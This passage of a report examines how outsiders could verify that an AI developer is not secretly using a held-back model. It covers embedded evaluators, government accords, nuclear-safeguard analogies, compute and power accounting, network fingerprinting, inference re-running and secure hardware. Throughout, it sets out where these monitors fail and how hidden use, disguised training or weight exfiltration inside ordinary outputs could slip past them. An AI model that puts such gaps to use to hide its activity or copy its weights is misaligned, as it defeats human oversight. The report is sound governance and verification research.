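Also in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. The descriptions of their tasks here are based on that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

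| Assessor | Length or form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including during internal use |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
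| Goodfire | Continuing collaboration | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these assessors has the job of checking whether a supposedly idle model is in use. Apollo Research comes closest because it looks at internal use. But OpenAI gives it access to "selected" public and unreleased models, so it has little chance of finding one that OpenAI left out.

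Assessors also have limited access to OpenAI's staff and internal messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious limitation here, because an engineer might mention there trying the stored model on a difficult bug. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

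Under the pilot's terms, Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers could learn a good deal if OpenAI refused to confirm in writing that a model had done no work. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the pilot and its choice of partners while considering it well short of Altman's promise.

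### The White House Accord and government tests

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
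2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This structure could support a claim of non-use if the company made it one of its controls that nobody runs the model. The internal team could check job records every week, and the outside auditor could repeat some of those checks. However, the accord has no such provision, and its first layer covers training and deployment, while a reserve model is arguably in neither. The accord also creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding, and Basu describes it as deliberately light-touch.

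The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models directly. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the center has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow tests before and after public release. If a developer submits a model it has held back from release, the government learns that the model exists and what it can do, but not what the developer does with other copies.

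*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that can be used to compare such arrangements. They run from a time-limited audit of a system up to continuous verification that should hold even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A claim about six months of non-use needs a level near the top of that scale, because an auditor who visits for a week learns mostly about that week, and a dishonest company could wait until the visit ends to use the model. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to fall in the middle, as it is continuing and fairly deep but depends on the company's own tools and goodwill.

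### Traces visible from outside

Outsiders sometimes learn about a hidden model without an inspector. Anthropic left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in a public data store, and employees of two companies told Axios about stronger unreleased models. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts also suggested a hidden model, because they could hardly have come from any model on sale. A sudden, unexplained improvement in a company's products might be weaker evidence of one.

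These traces usually appear late. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for a month before the draft became known. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The absence of public traces is stronger evidence that a model is idle when its use would be easier to notice. An outsider might start out thinking a model is equally likely to be in use or idle. If 3,000 employees were using it, there might be a 90% chance of a public trace within six months, so six months without one would lower the probability of use from 50% to about 9%. If one small team were using it to grade another model's answers, the chance of a trace might be 5%, and six months without one would lower the probability only to about 49%. The uses that matter most for a reserve model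 are mostly like the small team's, which are unlikely to leave a public trace.

### How far does the comparison with nuclear safeguards hold?

Other industries have also stored dangerous things and asked others to believe that they stay in storage. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, and Kwon and Casper point to the American inspectors who work on site at nuclear facilities. The closest parallel to checking a reserve model is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on stored uranium and plutonium.

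A country first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, and measure their radiation to confirm what is inside, then compare the results with the operator's accounts. They also fit seals and cameras so that on the next visit they can concentrate on anything that has changed. If plutonium is in a form suitable for quick use, the agency aims to detect the loss of about 8 kg, roughly what a first bomb would need, within a month.

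Much of this would carry over to AI. A developer could declare its reserve model, let inspectors record where the copies are, then seal the storage and accept regular visits. Inspectors could also come without warning, which would address the risk that a company uses the model once they leave.

Model weights are harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying a file of weights leaves nothing missing. An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the storage since inspectors sealed it, so a copy made the day before could be running in another building. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the new model may be much smaller than the original and contain none of its weights.

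Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with undeclared material. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stronger template agreement, which lets inspectors visit more places and ask about more activities in the countries that accept it. AI inspectors would need similar rights to look beyond the declared copies of a model. Those rights would also need a firm legal basis, because an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement without breaching the kind of legal obligation that a government usually breaches when it expels nuclear inspectors.

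Like hidden plutonium, a hidden copy of a model cannot be used without equipment. It needs chips and electricity to run, and inspectors may be able to measure both.

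## Which technical measurements could show that a model is not in use?

Most proposals for measuring AI computing from outside come from people planning treaties between rival states. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that software on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records showing how they had trained those weights, and governments would keep track of the chips. The system was meant to enforce limits on training, but an inspector could in principle search the same snapshots for a model held back from release.

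*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller plan with six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle work alone, but many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

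Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking that a developer's account of its computing is accurate and checking that it is complete. Inspectors need both checks to verify that a model is idle, because they have to know that every declared job used some other model and that no undeclared job ran. The developer therefore has to account for everything its chips do, which reveals far more than the claim itself.

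That makes confidentiality a serious problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement may be politically feasible only if states can tell whether the others are complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would show this while protecting each side's most important secrets. One option in the plan by Baker and colleagues is a small computing cluster, guarded by both sides, that would process the developer's data and output little more than a pass or fail.

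### How much computing would the model need?

Suppose the reserve model of February 2027 has 10^12 weights. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 2 × 10^12 operations in total. If 1,000 staff use 5 million tokens each per day, mostly through agents, their use takes about 10^22 operations a day.

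The developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their peak speed, a figure known as their utilisation, the fleet does about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day.

| Users | Tokens a day | Operations a day | Share of the fleet's work | Equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 billion | 10^22 | 0.3% | 290 |
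| 100 | 500 million | 10^21 | 0.03% | 29 |
| 10 | 50 million | 10^20 | 0.003% | 3 |

An inspector who accounted for 99% of the fleet's work could still miss every case in the table. The inspector would have to account for more than 99.7% of the work to rule out the thousand users, and more than 99.997% to rule out the ten.

These figures are rough. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the number of operations needed. Chips also tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training. At 10% utilisation, the thousand staff would need about 1,160 chips, still only about 1% of the fleet. Ten users would need at least 15 Nvidia H200s rather than three, because the model's two terabytes of weights have to fit in the chips' memory and each H200 has 141 gigabytes.

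Even ten people would use about 9 billion tokens between 1 March and 31 August. If the developer used the same amount of computing to generate training data, it would have a very large set of examples for improving another model.

### Accounting for all the computing

Compute accounting compares the work that chips did with the work that the declared jobs needed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula that cloud companies could use for each customer:

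computing done = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The cloud company adds up the results and checks them against the chip-hours it billed. A developer that runs its own jobs on its own chips may have no such bills, and an inspector would not want to rely on the developer's figures alone. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to use outside sensors instead:

1. Count the hours that chips were active, and compare them with the hours that the declared jobs would need if they ran efficiently.
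2. Estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, and compare it with the number that the declared jobs required.
3. Check that the pattern of each chip's power use over time fits a declared job.

The first method depends on knowing the utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can vary from below 1% to around 90%. If the inspector assumes that the declared jobs ran at 40% when they really ran at 41%, about 2,400 chips' worth of time is left unexplained, more than eight times what the thousand staff need. Utilisation figures for a whole fleet are unlikely to be accurate to within one percentage point.

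For the second method, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a power meter could fail to rule out. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's clock speed. The same total on the meter could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

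Hidden computing is expressed here as a fraction of what the machine could do at its peak. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16, which can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case may not be achievable, but in an actual test, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's peak ran without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

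The worst case fell sharply, to 0.059, if inspectors could re-run the declared work, observe the chips' clock speed, and make some favourable assumptions about the hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use.

Even a margin of 0.059 is much too coarse to show that a reserve model is not in use. The thousand staff would use about 0.12% of the fleet's *peak* capacity, roughly a fiftieth of that margin. The comparison is only a guide, because the measurements come from single chips and the paper gives no formula for a whole data centre. But better meters alone seem unlikely to close such a wide gap.

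Chips could also count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for a small security block on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that would reduce a usage allowance after every authorised computation. Another proposal would put a separate processor beside each chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Counting operations directly would avoid guesswork about energy, but nobody has yet published how much the separate processor would slow the chips down.

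### Recognising the kind of work

The third way of accounting relies on patterns. Large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and a quieter period when the chips exchange results. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, so most experiments have tried to distinguish training from inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use. But the developer controls the software that reports these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from a meter on a building's main power supply,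 since inspectors might have access only to that.

| Study | Data | Ordinary training | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, with 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% detected within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

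These results are promising for a treaty that limits training, particularly since Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguise made small training runs need 93–267% more computing. They are much less useful for showing that a reserve model is not in use. Its most likely uses are answering staff, grading, and writing data, all of which are inference, and a large developer runs other models for inference all day. A detector could label every chip's workload correctly and still not show which model was running. The detector could help if someone started fine-tuning the reserve model in a building where the developer had declared no training.

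A newer test looks for any undeclared work, not just training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it did its declared work or sat idle. A program learned the patterns in those recordings and then flagged any current that didn't fit them. On the test day, it detected all 188 bursts of hidden training that could be scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

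This comes closer to what an inspector of a reserve model needs, because any use of that model would be undeclared. But the hidden work was all training, and the only AI model in the test had 168 million weights, far fewer than the reserve model has. Kimpson did not test whether the method could distinguish one language model's inference from another's.

False alarms would be a problem in a large fleet too. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, inspectors would have about 2,700 alarms a day to investigate.

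The method also depends on good initial recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training, with no alarm to reveal the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and keep testing the monitor with work it should flag.

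### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Network traffic may be more useful than power here. Staff who use a model have to send it questions and receive its answers, and usually they are not in the same building as the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It would work as follows:

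1. The device computes a cryptographic hash of each piece of data that passes, meaning a short string that identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The inspector keeps the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check.
4. The facility tests whether the data came from a job that the developer declared.

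This method's precision depends on the number of checks rather than the quality of a meter. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect false reporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. If the reserve model's share of the records matched its share of the computing, about 1,100 checks would detect the thousand users. Detecting the ten users would take about 110,000 checks, which automation might make possible.

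The device is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out hidden connections to the building. The biggest gap for a reserve model is that the device records only traffic that crosses the boundary. If the model graded another model's answers in the same data centre, the questions and scores might never leave the building. Similar devices on the cables between servers could record some of that traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues are preparing a separate paper on them.

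### Re-running a sample of jobs

Traffic records do not prove which model produced an answer. A developer might declare that its public model wrote a piece of code when the reserve model did. To check, an inspector can rerun the declared model on the same input and compare its output with the original.

The comparison is complicated because a model can give different outputs to the same prompt. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but a developer can record the "seed", the number from which the computer generates its random choices, and the inspector can reuse it. Differences in rounding are harder to deal with. Chips round as they add numbers, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests they are handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers,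 even with the random choices turned off. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can also differ between types of chip, so a mismatch does not prove that the developer lied.

DiFR avoids this problem by measuring the size of the differences. For each token in the answer, a trusted copy of the model calculates which token it would have produced with the same seed, and how much higher that token scores than the one in the answer. Rounding should rarely change the token, and only when the scores are close. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Checking an answer takes less chip time than generating it, because the trusted copy can process all the answer's tokens at once.

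*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preventing theft. An attacker who controlled a developer's servers might smuggle the weights out by hiding them in ordinary answers, which would change some of the tokens. In tests on models of 3 to 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden information so much that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. These experiments do not show that a model is idle, but they give developers a commercial reason to install much of the equipment that inspectors would need. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic.

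Other researchers are trying to eliminate the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that when fixed hardware and software always repeat a calculation exactly, a checker can simply test whether two outputs are identical. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole-number arithmetic so that different machines give identical results if they process the work in the same order. The paper states that it demonstrates agreement between honestly run machines and does not yet provide a way to catch one run dishonestly.

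Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

Re-running works well for confirming a positive statement, such as "the public model wrote this answer". To support a claim of non-use, the records must also be complete, because an inspector can't choose to check a job that is missing from them. The inspector would therefore need something like the network device as well as re-running. The developer would have to keep prompts, outputs and seeds for the whole six months, although Baker and colleagues expect storing them to cost little.

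Grading is a further difficulty because a grader may produce only one score for each answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a single token usually contains too little information for a reliable decision, so an inspector would have to combine many scores. None of this seems impossible, but the largest model Rinberg tested had only 3% as many weights as the reserve model in the example.

### Custody of the weights

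An inspector could instead examine the file of weights. The simplest measure is for the developer to publish the file's hash, often called its fingerprint. Changing a single weight would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If the developer published the hash on 1 March and showed the file to an inspector on 31 August, the inspector could recompute the hash and confirm that this exact file existed by 1 March.

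A fingerprint of a model's weights doesn't show whether anyone has used the model. Running a model reads the weights without changing them, so the fingerprint would be the same no matter how many questions the model had answered. Copies also have the same fingerprint, so it doesn't show how many copies exist.

Publishing a fingerprint is still worthwhile, because it establishes which model the claim is about and developers could do it today at almost no cost. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a trusted registrar records a kind of fingerprint of the weights before anyone uses the model, and users can then check that later answers came from those weights. Again, this can prove that a model is in use but not that it isn't.

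**Encryption** can make the stored file unusable without other people's agreement. The developer encrypts the weights, divides the key into shares, and gives some of them to outsiders. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper about training models jointly on private data, uses a similar scheme, in which any group of key holders that reaches a chosen minimum size can decrypt.

The reserve model might have five shares, any four of which could unlock the file. The developer would hold two, and a regulator, an outside evaluator and an independent trustee would hold one each. Opening the file would then require the developer and at least two of the outsiders. A release within a day would still be possible if enough of the holders could respond quickly.

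Encrypting the weights is probably the most practical way to make a promise not to use a model harder to break, and the cryptography is mature. But it doesn't address readable copies left on the training machines or elsewhere. To check for those, inspectors would have to rely on the inventories and access logs. If the keyholders unlocked the file for a test, they would have to supervise the machines that received the readable weights and make sure nobody kept a copy.

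Secure hardware comes closest to recording use itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the basic technology, a protected area of a chip that even the computer's operating system cannot tamper with. The chip can sign a report on the software it has loaded. An inspector supplies a fresh number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

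*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that computes a fingerprint of a model's weights at start-up and signs a statement of which model it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a public log of such statements. If all the developer's machines worked this way, an inspector could search the log for the reserve model's fingerprint, and its absence would be good evidence that nobody had loaded that exact file.

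The log is useful only if the machines cannot run a model without making an entry. Baker and colleagues think that chips could enforce this by refusing to start with unapproved system software, but they expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be too weak. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in relevant security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in finished chips, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million AI chips at $120 billion. Logging would also have to cover nearly all the chips. If 1% lacked it, those 1,000 chips might be enough to serve all the staff in the example.

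### Altered copies and undeclared chips

A log of fingerprints identifies exact files, so it would not connect a model with the original after even a brief round of fine-tuning. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a different type of fingerprint that reflects the values of the weights, which would let an inspector link later versions to a registered one. *Attestable Audits* describes how secure hardware can certify which original a compressed model came from, but only if the developer compresses the model inside that hardware.

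Neither approach would identify a distilled model. To find one, an inspector would have to trace the source of a model's training data. Records like those Shavit proposed could help if they named the model that generated each set of examples. The inspector could then re-run a sample to check them. The inspector would also need records from before 1 March, because the reserve model could have generated the data in February.

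All four kinds of method also depend on knowing where the chips are. A power meter in one building cannot detect a copy of the model running in another. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared chips from their design. Cloud companies would have to provide records for any chips the developer rented from them, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the companies share such information with one another.

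For chips that developers own, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the locations and owners of random samples, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Ansari considers a register of advanced chips feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. A register would be much better than none, but it would be more useful for finding big secret data centres than for finding a few servers.

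Baker and colleagues designed their plan for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they suggest that tracking could exempt people with small quantities of chips. The thousand staff in the example might need only 290 chips, and the ten users could manage with two servers of eight chips each. At that scale, testimony from one engineer who had seen the model running would probably be better evidence than power meter readings.
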